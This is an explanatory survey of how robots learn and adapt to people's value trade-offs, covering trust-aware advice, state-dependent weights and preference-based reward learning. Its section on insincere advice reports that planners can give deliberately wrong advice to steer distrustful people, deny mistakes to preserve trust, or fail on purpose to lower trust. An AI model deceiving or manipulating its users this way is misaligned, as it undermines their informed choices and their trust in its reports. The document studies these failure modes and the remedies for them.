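The performance score measures performance against each person's own priorities, so it could not have shown that those priorities were wrong for the mission. Bhat and colleagues warn that adopting a person's weights serves that person but may not be best for the team's task. Suppose a soldier's health weight is 0.5 and the organisation running the mission wants 0.8. At a threat probability of 0.5, an adaptive robot would advise going in unprotected. The soldier might trust the robot more for that advice, and the mission would score well by the soldier's own weights.

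The University of Michigan article suggests using the method in a rehabilitation robot, which has to balance a patient's pain against their recovery. Patients differ in how much pain they would accept to recover sooner, so a robot with one fixed trade-off would suit only some of them. But a robot that fully adopts the weights of a patient in severe pain might recommend so little exercise that the patient later regrets it. A physiotherapist would probably also want a say.

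A robot that adopts a person's weights can still recommend actions the person would not choose. At a threat probability of 0.5, the noisy-rational model predicts that a person with a health weight of 0.8 will go in unprotected 12% of the time when left alone. A robot with the same weight would recommend protection every time, which could prevent some of these mistakes. Bhat and Shi cite simulations by Milli and colleagues in which a robot served an imperfectly rational person better by following an estimate of their underlying preferences than by following their orders.

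For extremely cautious people, Bhat and colleagues suggest a compromise between the person's weights and the robot's own, though they did not test it. If the person's health weight is 0.95 and the robot's, set by its designer, is 0.65, the average is 0.80, which raises the threshold for recommending protection from about 0.05 to 0.25. Someone still has to choose the robot's weight and how much it should count.

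The robot may also influence the person's weights. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (2026) argues for modelling influence in both directions, since a robot's actions shape the person's trust, expectations and comfort while it learns from that person. A patient who has spent a month with an undemanding robot may come to expect easy sessions, and the robot would then learn that expectation as a preference.

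### Why a planner may give insincere advice

A trust-aware planner chooses advice based on its predicted effects. If the robot predicts that advising the opposite of what it has calculated will lead to a better result, a reward made up only of health and time does not penalize it for doing so.

Guo and colleagues showed how this can happen by changing one assumption about people. In Bhat and Shi's model, a person who does not trust the robot ignores it, which researchers call disuse. Under Guo and colleagues' reverse-psychology model, that person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. They deploy with probability t if the robot recommends it, and with probability 1−t if the robot advises against it. The difference is now 2t−1, so

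advantage of recommending protection = (2t−1) × (R₁ − R₀)

At a trust of 0.3, the multiplier is −0.4. If protection is better by 2, recommending it earns 0.8 less than advising against it. The robot should therefore advise against protection to get the person to take it.

This problem gets worse when the robot plans ahead. A person whose trust is 0.1 is as predictable as one whose trust is 0.9, so very low trust is as valuable to the robot as very high trust. Failures also change trust faster than successes do. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, when trust was close to 0.5, the best policy was sometimes to lower it by deliberately giving bad advice.

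This behaviour disappeared with the disuse model, where the multiplier is t, which is never negative. The disuse model is also needed to learn the weights. Under the reverse psychology model, the chance that a person follows advice depends only on trust, so their choices would contain no information about how they value health and time.

### Rewarding trust

Guo and colleagues' remedy was to add a bonus to the reward whenever a recommendation raises trust:

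reward = task reward + λ(k) if trust rises

The bonus at building k is λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)). It falls from about 30 at the first building to 0.04 at the fifteenth and last, so the robot prioritizes trust early and the task later. With the bonus, the planner gave honest advice in most situations, even when trust started slightly below 0.5. At the last building it still gave insincere advice to people with low trust, because the bonus was almost zero and no buildings remained.

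They simulated 10,000 missions in each condition to measure the loss in performance. The figures below are for a robot that has accurate sensors and assumes people use reverse psychology. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | How people actually respond to low trust | Score without bonus | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Reverse psychology | −798 | −801 |
| 0.33 | Reverse psychology | −768 | −833 |
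| 0.33 | Disuse | −809 | −763 |

The bonus barely lowered the score when trust started high. When trust started low and people really did the opposite of what they were told, honesty made the missions go worse, though trust ended at 0.35 instead of 0.22. In the last row, the robot was wrong about people and its insincere advice did more harm than good, so the bonus improved the score.

This leaves open how large the bonus should be. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, designed one with a limit on the damage it can do to the task. A function φ gives a value to each level of trust, and the bonus at each building is

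γ·φ(new trust) − φ(old trust)

When the robot adds up the discounted bonuses over N buildings, the intermediate values of φ cancel, leaving γᴺ·φ(final trust) − φ(starting trust). The robot therefore can't collect extra reward by repeatedly losing and regaining trust, as Knox and Stone's robot could by repeating praised steps. The bonus can reduce the expected task reward by at most γᴺ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible final values of φ. If γ is 1 and φ runs from 0 to 5, the loss is at most 5 units over the whole mission, however many buildings there are. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, the method raised trust with slightly worse task performance.

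Even with a limit on lost task reward, a trust bonus can make a robot dishonest, because the bonus favours advice that is likely to look right afterwards, which can differ from good advice. For the person with a health weight of 0.8, at a threat probability of 0.3 and a trust of 0.5, recommending protection is better for the task by 0.2. But that recommendation will look right only 30% of the time, while the opposite one will look right 70% of the time. If the robot receives a bonus of 1 each time its advice looks right, the wrong advice earns 0.4 more in expected bonus, so the robot gives it. Mangalindan and colleagues' study of delivery robots points to a similar risk. Of the responses to failure they compared, a long explanation was best at repairing trust, but denial was best at preventing its loss, so a robot rewarded for trust would have a reason to deny its mistakes.

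Bhat and colleagues argue in their 12-person study that the bonus is unnecessary if people respond to low trust with disuse and the robot has the same weights as they do. The formulas mostly support this, because under those conditions honest advice is best for the current building at any level of trust above zero, and higher trust makes later advice more useful. Close calls may be an exception. At a threat probability of 0.26, honest advice to the same person gains only 0.04 and has a 74% chance of looking wrong afterwards. If enough buildings remain, the planner may recommend the other option to preserve trust.

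Sometimes a planner has a reason to lower trust instead. Chen and colleagues computed a policy for a robot that drops the wine glass 90% of the time and can also fail on purpose. The robot reached for the can first to gauge the person's trust. If the person did not step in, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be more likely to stop it when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The reduced trust was better founded, but the robot had produced it by deception. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm could not speak. A robot that could speak might warn the person that it will probably drop the glass.

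## Deciding whether weights should be fixed or depend on the state

The robots that advised students in the search mission all treated a person's health weight as constant. This assumption may not hold when very little time remains, because taking more risks can then save enough time to complete the mission, according to the University of Michigan article. Bhat said in the article that he and his colleagues wanted to drop the assumption next.

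State-dependent weights are trade-off weights that change with the state. The reward becomes

R(s) = w(s)·φ(s) = w₁(s)φ₁(s) + … + wₙ(s)φₙ(s)

The features still measure what happens, but the robot now calculates the weights afresh in each state. (In the search mission the features also depend on the action, which makes no difference to the argument.)

### When the advice changes

Suppose a person's health weight is 0.8 at the start of a mission and falls steadily to 0.6 as time runs out. Every building has a threat probability of 0.5, and an injury and a deployment each have a loss of 10, as before.

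| Weights used | Health weight | Reward for deploying | Expected reward for going in unprotected | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's, at the start | 0.8 | −2 | −4 | Deploy |
| Person's, at the end | 0.6 | −4 | −3 | Do not deploy |
| Constant, at any time | 0.7 | −3 | −3.5 | Deploy |

The person's preference switches when their health weight passes 0.67, two-thirds of the way through the mission. In a mission of 40 buildings, a robot with a constant weight of 0.7 therefore gives the wrong advice at the last 13. If the person follows it, they lose a total of 7 units of reward, measured by their own weights at the time.

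The loss would be smaller in most missions. At a threat probability of 0.9 the person wants protection throughout, and at 0.1 they never want it, so a robot with a constant weight gives the right advice in both cases. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that robot would be wrong at about four of the 40 buildings, and the total loss would be about 2.

A robot that learns a constant weight from this person will reach a compromise that depends on which states supplied the data. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the person, when choosing alone, deploys 88% of the time at the start and 27% at the end. If half the robot's data comes from each stage, the best-fitting constant weight is 0.69, and the robot always recommends protection at a threat probability of 0.5. If two-thirds of the data comes from the end, the best fit is 0.66, and the robot never recommends protection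 at that probability. More data in the same proportions only makes the robot more certain of the compromise weight.

### Rewriting variable weights as constant ones

State-dependent weights are less of a departure from constant ones than they may appear. Let c be the share of the mission's time that has passed, from 0 to 1. The person's health weight is then 0.8 − 0.2c and their time weight is 0.2 + 0.2c. Multiplying out the reward gives

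R = −0.8·(health lost) − 0.2·(time lost) + 0.2·(c × health lost) − 0.2·(c × time lost)

This is a weighted sum of four features with constant weights. The features are the two original ones and the same two multiplied by c. Both versions give the same reward in every state, so they predict the same choices and no amount of feedback can distinguish them. The same rewriting works whenever the weights are linear in the context variables, which are the parts of the state that affect the weights.

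The dispute over constant weights is therefore partly about which features to include. One engineer may say that the weights change as time runs out, and another that the list lacks a feature for losses late in the mission, but both may be describing the same reward. A robot with neither changing weights nor the extra feature has the familiar problem of a missing feature. Methods for learning constant weights work without modification if the robot has the product features.

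Making the weights depend on the state means learning more numbers. With n features and m context variables, the linear version has n(1 + m) weights instead of n, so eight features and five context variables require 48 weights instead of 8. In the search mission, the health and time weights add up to 1, so one context variable raises the count only from one number to two. A table with a separate health weight for each combination of ten levels of health and ten levels of time would have 100 numbers.

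w(s) needs some restriction. Without one, the formula can fit any reward in every state with at least one non-zero feature, because some choice of weights will produce the required value. The claim that weights depend on the state can therefore be tested only after specifying how they may depend on it.

Letting the weights vary also makes their scale matter. Making constant weights add up to 1 doesn't affect decisions, but making varying weights add up to 1 in each state fixes how losses at different times compare. Suppose the armoured robot has enough battery for one more deployment. Deploying it at an early building, with a health weight of 0.8 and a threat probability of 0.5, gains 2. Deploying it at a late one, with a health weight of 0.6 and a threat probability of 0.9, gains 1.4, so the team should use the battery early. If the person's late weights were instead 1.2 for health and 0.8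 for time, in the same ratio but twice as large, the late gain would be 2.8 and the team should wait.

Doubling the late weights doesn't change which action the person prefers at any single building. It would make their late choices more consistent, but so would a higher rationality coefficient. To learn how early and late losses compare, the robot has to ask about both in one question, such as whether the person would rather risk an injury now or near the end.

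### A stable preference with a changing exchange rate

A person's trade-off can also change during a mission while their underlying preference stays the same. Let H be the percentage of health remaining and T the percentage of time remaining, and suppose the person's satisfaction with a state is

U = 0.7·ln H + 0.3·ln T

Because of the logarithm, each extra point of health or time is worth less when there is already plenty. One more point of health adds about 0.7/H and one more point of time adds about 0.3/T, so one point of time is worth about 0.3H/(0.7T) points of health.

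| Health remaining | Time remaining | Health points worth one point of time | Equivalent health weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The exchange rate between health and time varies by a factor of 16 in this table, although the numbers 0.7 and 0.3 never change. The person's weights depend on the state when expressed in terms of points lost, but they are constant in terms of logarithms, so a robot that uses logarithms still has only one number to learn.

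The robot's advice also changes with the time remaining. This example ignores later buildings and uses one with a threat probability of 0.5, where an injury removes 10 points of health and a deployment takes 10 points of time. With 80% of both health and time remaining, deploying lowers U by 0.040 and going in unprotected lowers it by 0.047 on average, so the robot recommends protection. With health still at 80% but only 20% of the time left, deploying lowers U by 0.208, while the expected loss from going in unprotected is still 0.047, so the robot recommends going in unprotected.

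The logarithmic version has another advantage. If the reward at each building is the change in U, the intermediate values cancel when the robot adds them up, as they did in Guo and colleagues' trust bonus, so the total depends only on the health and time left at the end. Freely varying weights do not guarantee this, so a planner that uses them can gain reward by steering towards states in which harm is penalised less. In the invented mission, an injury has a penalty of 8 at the start and 6 at the end. Suppose one building has a threat probability of 0.2 and the soldier would enter it unprotected at either stage. If the robot can choose the order of the search, leaving that building until last lowers the expected penalty by 0.4, even though the injury would be just as bad for the soldier.

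The logarithm is still a guess about the shape of people's preferences. It makes the last minute of the mission extremely valuable, which would be wrong for someone who has nearly finished searching and doesn't need the remaining time.

### One reward inferred from several environments

Constant weights need less data, are easier to inspect, and give the robot a definite trade-off in states that nobody demonstrated. Designers may also infer state dependence where none exists, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

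Suppose a designer sets the health weight separately for three towns:

| Threat probability in the town | Advice the designer wants | Weights that produce it | Weight the designer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Deploy | Above 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | Deploy | Above 0.77 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | Do not deploy | Below 0.83 | 0.5 |

A constant weight of 0.8 would give the right advice in all three towns, even though the weights in the last column look like priorities that change from town to town.

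Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, turned this into a method. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every training environment, and they often find that a change which corrects the robot in one environment breaks its behaviour in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer tune a separate reward for each environment, then treat the separate rewards as evidence about a single true one. If w̃ is the designer's list of weights for an environment and w is a candidate for the true weights, the probability of the designer choosing w̃ is

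P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(κ·R(ξ(w̃); w))

Here ξ(w̃) is the trajectory the robot would follow in that environment if it planned with w̃. This applies the noisy-rational model to the designer, who tends to pick weights that lead to behaviour that scores well under the true reward. The method multiplies these probabilities across environments and by a prior to get a posterior over the true weights. The robot then plans with the posterior mean.

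Ratner and colleagues compared tuning a robot's reward separately in each environment with tuning it for all the environments together. They tested 30 people in a simple grid world and 60 people with a simulated robot arm, and each participant tried both methods. The arm's reward had four features, based on its distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Tuning the environments separately took 51% less time on average, and the resulting rewards led to 70% less regret in environments not used for tuning. Participants also found separate tuning easier.

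In further grid-world tests with five features in total, separate tuning helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. It made little difference when every environment contained all five, since the designer still had to balance all of them at once, or when each contained only two, because a single trade-off is easy to set either way.

However, every participant saw a target trajectory that came from one hidden reward. The studies therefore show how to recover a common reward when there is one, but they do not test whether people's own weights stay constant. The method could still help check for state dependence. If no single set of weights explains the rewards a designer chose in different environments, even allowing for mistakes, either the weights vary or a feature is missing.

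### Adjusting the features to the context

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that a person's preference often stays the same even when a change in context means the robot should behave differently. In their example, a robot arm works near a stove. Someone who cares more about safety than speed does so whether the stove is on or off, but the arm's distance from the stove matters little for safety when the stove is cold.

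They therefore keep the weights constant and change the features:

φ′ᵢ(s) = fᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

R(s) = w·φ′(s)

Each fᵢ is a small neural network that takes a raw feature, such as the distance from the stove, and the whole state. It returns a context-adjusted feature, which the researchers call a calibrated feature. When the stove is off, the network should return the same value for every distance. The network has to learn from feedback that the stove's heat is the relevant context, because nobody labels it as such.

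Mathematically, this form includes state-dependent weights, because fᵢ can multiply the raw feature by a number that depends on the state. Keeping w separate, however, lets the robot reuse what it has learned. Once it has learned how heat affects the importance of distance, it can keep that network and learn only a new w for another task, or for someone who cares more about speed. This separation may not hold if the person's priorities shift with the context, for example because they panic as the deadline approaches.

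The robot learns the networks by asking about one feature at a time. It shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot respects that feature better, or whether the two are equal. For the distance from a laptop, the person might choose a state with an empty mug near the laptop over one with a full mug near it. For the distance from the stove, any two states with the stove off would be equal. The question doesn't involve trade-offs between features, so a person who values speed and one who values safety can give the same answer.

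The answers go into the usual logistic formula, with the adjusted feature in place of the reward and a rationality coefficient of 1, to give the probability P of choosing the first state. Training then minimises

L = [λ × (loss from "equal" answers) + (loss from other answers)] / (number of answers)

Both losses are cross-entropy. For an "equal" answer, the loss is −½·log P − ½·log(1−P), which is lowest, at 0.69, when the two states have the same feature value. If the values differ by 1, it rises to 0.81. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set λ to 10, so "equal" answers have a strong influence. These are the answers that teach the network when a feature stops mattering. (They also added a small penalty on large outputs.)

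The robot then learns w from comparisons in which a person says which of two states they prefer overall. The feature networks stay fixed at this stage.

### Simulations and a user study

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, and varied the block's weight, the cup's fullness and the utensil's sharpness. Each task had three features, such as distance from the stove and height above the table. For comparison, they trained networks that learn a shared description of the state from preferences on 1 to 50 training tasks, without separating context from priorities. Each method first received 300 answers, which the new method divided equally between its three features. Each method then had to learn ten unfamiliar rewards, with a few comparisons for each reward.

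The table shows how often the learned reward picked the correct state from a pair it had not seen in training.

| Object carried | Adjusted features, 5 comparisons | Best rival, 5 comparisons | Adjusted features, 10 comparisons | Best rival, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

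The lead reached 15 percentage points when only one feature depended on the context, although in that test the researchers specified that feature for their method. Counting only the five comparisons also understates the effort, since a person would first have to answer the other 300 questions. Answering them would be worthwhile only if the robot used the features for several tasks.

The simulated people had rewards of exactly the form the method assumes, with constant weights on context-adjusted features. The comparison did not include the simplest alternative, constant weights on hand-written products such as distance multiplied by heat. The experiment therefore shows that the method learns this kind of reward efficiently, but not that real people's rewards have this form. The method also had trouble with rare contexts. Because the robot chose its pairs of states at random, it did not fully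 learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty.

Twelve people then taught a robot arm how far to stay from a person when holding utensils of different sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove at different heats. Each person answered 100 questions about each feature, and each set was expected to take 8 to 10 minutes. They then inspected the features the robot had learned from different numbers of their answers, and rated from 4 to 28 how well each one matched their preference.

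| Answers used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0 (raw feature) | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

Every adjusted version scored significantly higher than the raw feature. Using 50 answers was significantly better than using 25, but another 50 added little. Participants rated coloured maps of one feature at a time, not the robot's movements, and the researchers told them which part of the context to think about. The study therefore supports the claim that people can teach the effect of a context they have in mind, but does not show that a robot planning with all the learned features would behave better.

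The participants also disagreed about how context should matter. Six of the 12 simply wanted sharper utensils kept further from the person, while others added conditions, such as a zone around the person that no utensil should enter. For the stove, seven wanted more distance as the heat increased. One made an exception for when the arm was holding a spatula, and another described a fixed circle around the stove without mentioning heat. For that person, a constant weight on whether the arm is inside the circle might be enough. A context-adjusted feature learned from one user may therefore need changing for the next, which reduces the benefit of reusing it.

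### Situation-dependent weights in driving

Ratner and colleagues mention a designer who tunes a car's reward in clear weather and forgets to specify that the car should slow down on a wet road. One remedy is to give the distance to the car in front a larger weight in the rain. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues cite 2020 work by Nishi and Shimosaka that predicts driving behaviour with a reward that depends on both features and context, where context takes one of a set of discrete values.

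The number of weights grows quickly if every situation has its own set. With eight features, four kinds of weather and three kinds of road, a car would need 96 weights, and it might have very little data for snow on a motorway. Data from one situation would have to help set the weights for others, for instance through a linear formula with one adjustment for the weather and another for the road.

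A better feature can remove some of the need for state-dependent weights. A car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) takes about 29 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road and about 51 metres on a wet one, assuming friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4. A gap of 60 metres therefore leaves a margin of 31 metres on the dry road and only 9 metres on the wet one, before allowing for reaction time. If the feature is this margin instead of the gap, a constant weight will make the car more cautious in the rain, and also on ice, where the designer may have no data.

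That works because physics explains why the gap matters more on a wet road. It would not help with a passenger who accepts harder braking than usual because they are late for a flight. The road and weather are the same as usual, so the robot would need to know that the passenger is in a hurry, whether it uses that to change a weight or includes it in a new feature.

### A direct comparison in simulation

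In 2025, Bhat and colleagues compared constant and state-dependent weights. They learned a state-dependent reward function in a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used it to simulate a robot with each kind of reward. The state-dependent reward led to better trust and team performance, especially when the team explored more of the possible states.

The invented mission suggests why exploration would matter. If the team stays close to the starting state, the person's health weight remains near 0.8, so a constant weight of 0.8 does as well as one that depends on the state. The constant weight does worse only when the mission reaches states where the person's trade-off is noticeably different.

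The researchers also set the risk levels so that the two robots would give different advice. This is reasonable for a first comparison, because robots that give identical advice cannot differ in trust or performance. But the size of the benefit in these simulations is therefore not an estimate of the benefit in an ordinary mission. As in the invented mission, a constant weight may lose much less when threat probabilities vary from building to building.

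It is not yet known whether real people would respond the same way, and Bhat and colleagues describe their results as a starting point for a human study. The adaptive robot in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* already gained extra trust with constant weights when it started from a uniform prior, so a human study would need to measure how much more trust state-dependent weights add. Late advice that conflicts with a person's current priorities could lower their trust as well as their score, which would matter for a trust-aware planner, but some people may not notice an occasional mismatch.

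### Choosing a model for a particular task

A robotics team can test whether state-dependent weights are worth having before building them into a robot:

1. Collect choices from people in varied states.
2. Fit a model with constant weights and one with state-dependent weights to the same choices.
3. Compare how well they predict choices that neither model has seen.
4. Count how many recommendations would change, and how much the changes are worth.

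In the search mission, the first step is to present people with randomly chosen combinations of health, time and threat probability. Data from ordinary missions could be misleading because cautious people deploy the armoured robot more often, and so run short of time more often. If researchers pooled everyone's choices, the low-time states would come mostly from cautious people, and the health weight would seem to rise as time ran out even if each person's weight were constant. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the states and collecting several answers from each person. People should also choose without the robot's advice, since a choice that follows advice reveals little about their weights.

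For the second step, the constant model has one unknown weight. A linear model has three unknowns: a starting value, an effect of time remaining and an effect of health remaining. The logarithmic model is worth including because it has only one unknown but still lets the trade-off vary. All of them need the same assumptions about errors, and the rationality coefficient may also depend on time pressure. Suppose a person deploys 88% of the time at a threat probability of 0.5 early in the mission and 62% of the time near the end. Their health weight may have fallen from 0.8 to 0.7, or it may still be 0.8 while haste has reduced their rationality coefficient from 1 to 0.25. At a threat probability of 0.2 near the end, they would deploy 17% of the time under the first explanation and 48% under the second. The team can separate these explanations only if it asks about more than one threat level.

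The third step guards against fitting noise, because a model with more parameters nearly always fits its training data better. Cross-entropy loss on unseen choices is a suitable score. In the invented mission, if half the choices at a threat probability of 0.5 come from the very start and half from the very end, the correct state-dependent model has an average loss of 0.47, while the best constant model has 0.68. For a person whose weights are constant, the extra parameters would usually make the predictions slightly worse.

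The choices to hold back for testing depend on how the team will use the robot. If the robot will work with new people, the team should hold back every choice made by some of the people in the data. If it may reach states that are rare in the data, the team should hold back every choice from a whole region, such as the last five minutes of a mission. A straight line that fits the middle of a mission can be badly wrong near the end, and a small random sample of held-back choices might not reveal this.

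The fourth step is needed because better predictions do not always change the advice. The count should use states the robot is likely to meet in practice, with realistic threat probabilities, instead of the states the team chose for the experiment. For each changed recommendation, the team can then calculate the regret from following the constant model, judged by the model that predicted people better. If only four of 40 recommendations change, with a total regret of 2, a constant weight that everyone can inspect may be the better choice. But if all four are for a badly injured soldier, the average hides most of the important information, and the team should examine each case.

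## Learning a separate reward for each quality

Whether trade-off weights are constant or vary with the state, a robot usually has to infer them from answers that come without reasons. Suppose a robot delivers coffee twice. The first delivery is 1 unit faster. The second is 2 units gentler, so the cup shakes less, and it also stays 2 units further from the furniture. The person prefers the second. With a rationality coefficient of 1, two very different sets of weights explain this answer equally well:

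| Speed weight | Gentleness weight | Clearance weight | Second delivery's return minus first's | Chance of choosing the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 75% |

A robot that assigned the two sets equal probability beforehand still does afterwards. But the two sets would lead to opposite choices between a gentle route close to the furniture and a rough route far from it.

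A neural-network reward can also come to depend on differences that didn't matter to the person. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one because of its size. The network may learn to give red boxes higher rewards, and later score a small red box above a large blue one.

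The person's reason for preferring an option may also change from one comparison to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on ratings of language-model answers, warns that when an option has both strengths and weaknesses, people judge it by whichever aspect stands out. It recommends replacing broad criteria with specific ones.

### Asking for the reason

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for your choice? They model the answer as

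P(feature f | w) = exp(κ·w_f·|ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(κ·w_i·|ΔΦ_i|)

where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories' totals for feature f, and the sum covers all the features. With κ at 1, a person with the first set of weights would name gentleness 56% of the time, and one with the second set 21%. If the person names gentleness, the probability of the first set rises from 50% to 73%.

Ten people trained one simulated car with 20 ordinary comparisons and another with 20 comparisons that included the extra question. In ten new situations, they preferred the driving of the car trained with the extra question 74% of the time. Its training used two answers per pair instead of one, so the result shows that people can teach more with each pair they watch, but doesn't show that each answer teaches more.

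This method needs features that people can understand. Hwang and colleagues instead use reasons in ordinary language, such as "because it avoids collisions", and train the reward network to base each preference mainly on the aspects of the trajectory that match the reason. In simulated tasks, their rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from competing methods when accidental correlations changed.

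### What people leave unmentioned

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for three things. In their main task, a person sees two mushrooms and says which they prefer overall, which has the better colour, shape, smell and so on, and which features mattered for the overall choice. The reward model trains on both kinds of comparison:

L = (1−b)·L(overall) + b·L(features)

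Each part is the usual cross-entropy loss, and b was 0.5 in their experiments.

Peng and colleagues infer that any feature the person leaves out did not matter for that choice. The software creates new pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features and keeping the same answer. If the coffee drinker mentions only gentleness, one new pair puts the second delivery closer to the furniture than the first and still marks the second as preferred. That answer has a probability of 67% under the first set of weights and 21% under the second, so the new pair helps distinguish the two sets. If the person mentions two of six features, one answer can produce 15 new pairs.

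However, people may mention only what decided their choice, not everything they care about. Suppose the coffee drinker wanted a faster delivery but chose the slower one because it was gentler. Swapping the speeds creates a pair in which the preferred delivery is also the faster one. That preference is correct, but the two pairs together suggest that speed doesn't matter, so training pulls its weight towards zero. The feature questions would still show that the person likes speed, but not how much.

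In simulations with mushrooms described by six features, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer pairs than a method that used only overall comparisons. The reduction was largest when only one feature mattered. Peng and colleagues show the reduction in learning curves but do not give a single number for it. The method also needed fewer examples in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 identified the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

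Thirty-six people then tried the mushroom task, 12 with each kind of question. Those who compared features as well as whole mushrooms took longer than those who compared only whole mushrooms, and found the task harder and more frustrating. The third group, who also described the important features, had the most to do but did not differ significantly from the mushrooms-only group on any of these measures. The groups were small, so this may reflect differences between the people in them. Everyone worked from an assigned reward function, so the study does not show how well people can identify their own reasons.

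### Letting people name the qualities

A fixed list of features can leave out something people care about. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities themselves. A person watches two videos of a robot plating toast, writes down qualities such as "speed" or "hygiene", and says which attempt was better on each. If the person calls the attempts equal on a quality, the researchers discard that label.

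A vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text, then learns to score a trajectory on any named quality q:

r(ξ, q) = Σ g(o₁…o_t, q)

Here o₁…o_t are the camera images up to time t, and g is the score the network outputs at time t. Training applies the usual logistic formula to each quality separately. The network takes the quality's name as part of its input, so what it learns about "fast" can also apply to "speed".

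Torne and colleagues train the policy to imitate all the recorded trajectories, good and bad, with each trajectory's scores written into its instructions. They do not train it to maximise a weighted sum of these scores. A speed score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average in the data. After training, a user can ask for high scores on the qualities they want. The robot can then make new attempts for people to compare, and the process repeats.

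### Six tasks and a 38-point gain

Four of the tasks used a real robot arm, and two were simulated. In one simulated task, the robot had to put two objects into containers in the right order. In the other, it had to place a nut on one of two pegs.

The researchers compared their method with behavioural cloning and with filtered cloning, which adds the robot's own successful attempts to the demonstrations. They also trained two versions of the same kind of policy on overall preferences, one with the same number of video pairs as their method and one with about as many labels (fewer for the shorts, because of the cost). The table shows success rates on the real robot over 20 attempts per method on each task.

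| Task | Separate qualities | Filtered cloning | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 65% | 64% | 77% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Cube into a chosen bowl | 81% | 29% | 43% | 19% |
| Average | 75% | 37% | 33% | 34% |

Torne and colleagues report an average gain of 38 points over filtered cloning (75% against 37%). This average covers only the four tasks in their table, although they mention all six alongside it. Filtered cloning was the best rival method on average but not at every task, and the average gain over the best rival at each task is 30 points. The researchers designed the cube task to test whether a user could redirect the policy, which was not possible with the rival methods. Without that task, the gain over filtered cloning is 33 points.

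The gap between 75% and 34% is the clearest evidence for splitting preferences, because the policies in the first and last columns learned in the same way and, except for the shorts, from similar numbers of labels. However, these figures measure task success, not how closely the robot matched anyone's preferred trade-off. They are also weak evidence for letting people choose their own words, because the researchers set the qualities in advance for every real task except plating toast.

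In simulation, the advantage was less consistent. On the container task, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for overall preferences with the same number of labels, a difference well within the uncertainty. On the peg task, the demonstrations included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The new policy combined the two and reached the right peg in about a quarter less time than the fastest competing method.

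Another simulated comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the policy uses the scores. When the researchers averaged the scores for the different qualities and used the average to decide how closely to imitate each trajectory, success at the container task fell to 18%.

### Peeling with a knife

People can judge some qualities more objectively than others. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to peel fruit and vegetables using force readings and two cameras. They recorded 50 demonstrations for cucumbers, 150 for apples and 200 for potatoes. In each demonstration, a person operating the arm remotely made a single stroke. The team started with a policy trained to imitate these demonstrations.

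One expert then labelled the apple and potato strokes in two ways. For each half-second, the expert put the thickness of the peel into one of six categories. The expert also gave the whole stroke a score from 0 to 9 for qualities such as smoothness and continuity. Lookup tables converted both labels to values between 0 and 1, which the researchers combined as

reward = a·(thickness value) + (1−a)·(overall value)

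The researchers set the weight a by hand to 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. On an apple, a segment that is too thick might have a thickness value of 0.3. If the stroke as a whole was excellent, with a value of 1, the segment's reward is 0.41. But if the peel is excessively thick, the thickness value is 0 and the researchers ignore the overall value, however good the stroke was.

A small neural network learned to predict this reward from the robot's observations and actions. On strokes held back from training, it ranked pairs in the same order as the expert more than 90% of the time. The researchers then froze the imitation policy and trained a second network to add a correction to each action:

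final action = original action + correction

The correction network learned from the differences between the demonstrated actions and the original policy's actions. Each action's influence on training grew exponentially with its reward. A penalty on large corrections kept the robot close to movements it could already make.

| Reward used for the correction | Apple success | Apple score (0–9) | Potato success | Potato score (0–9) |
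|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Overall score only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

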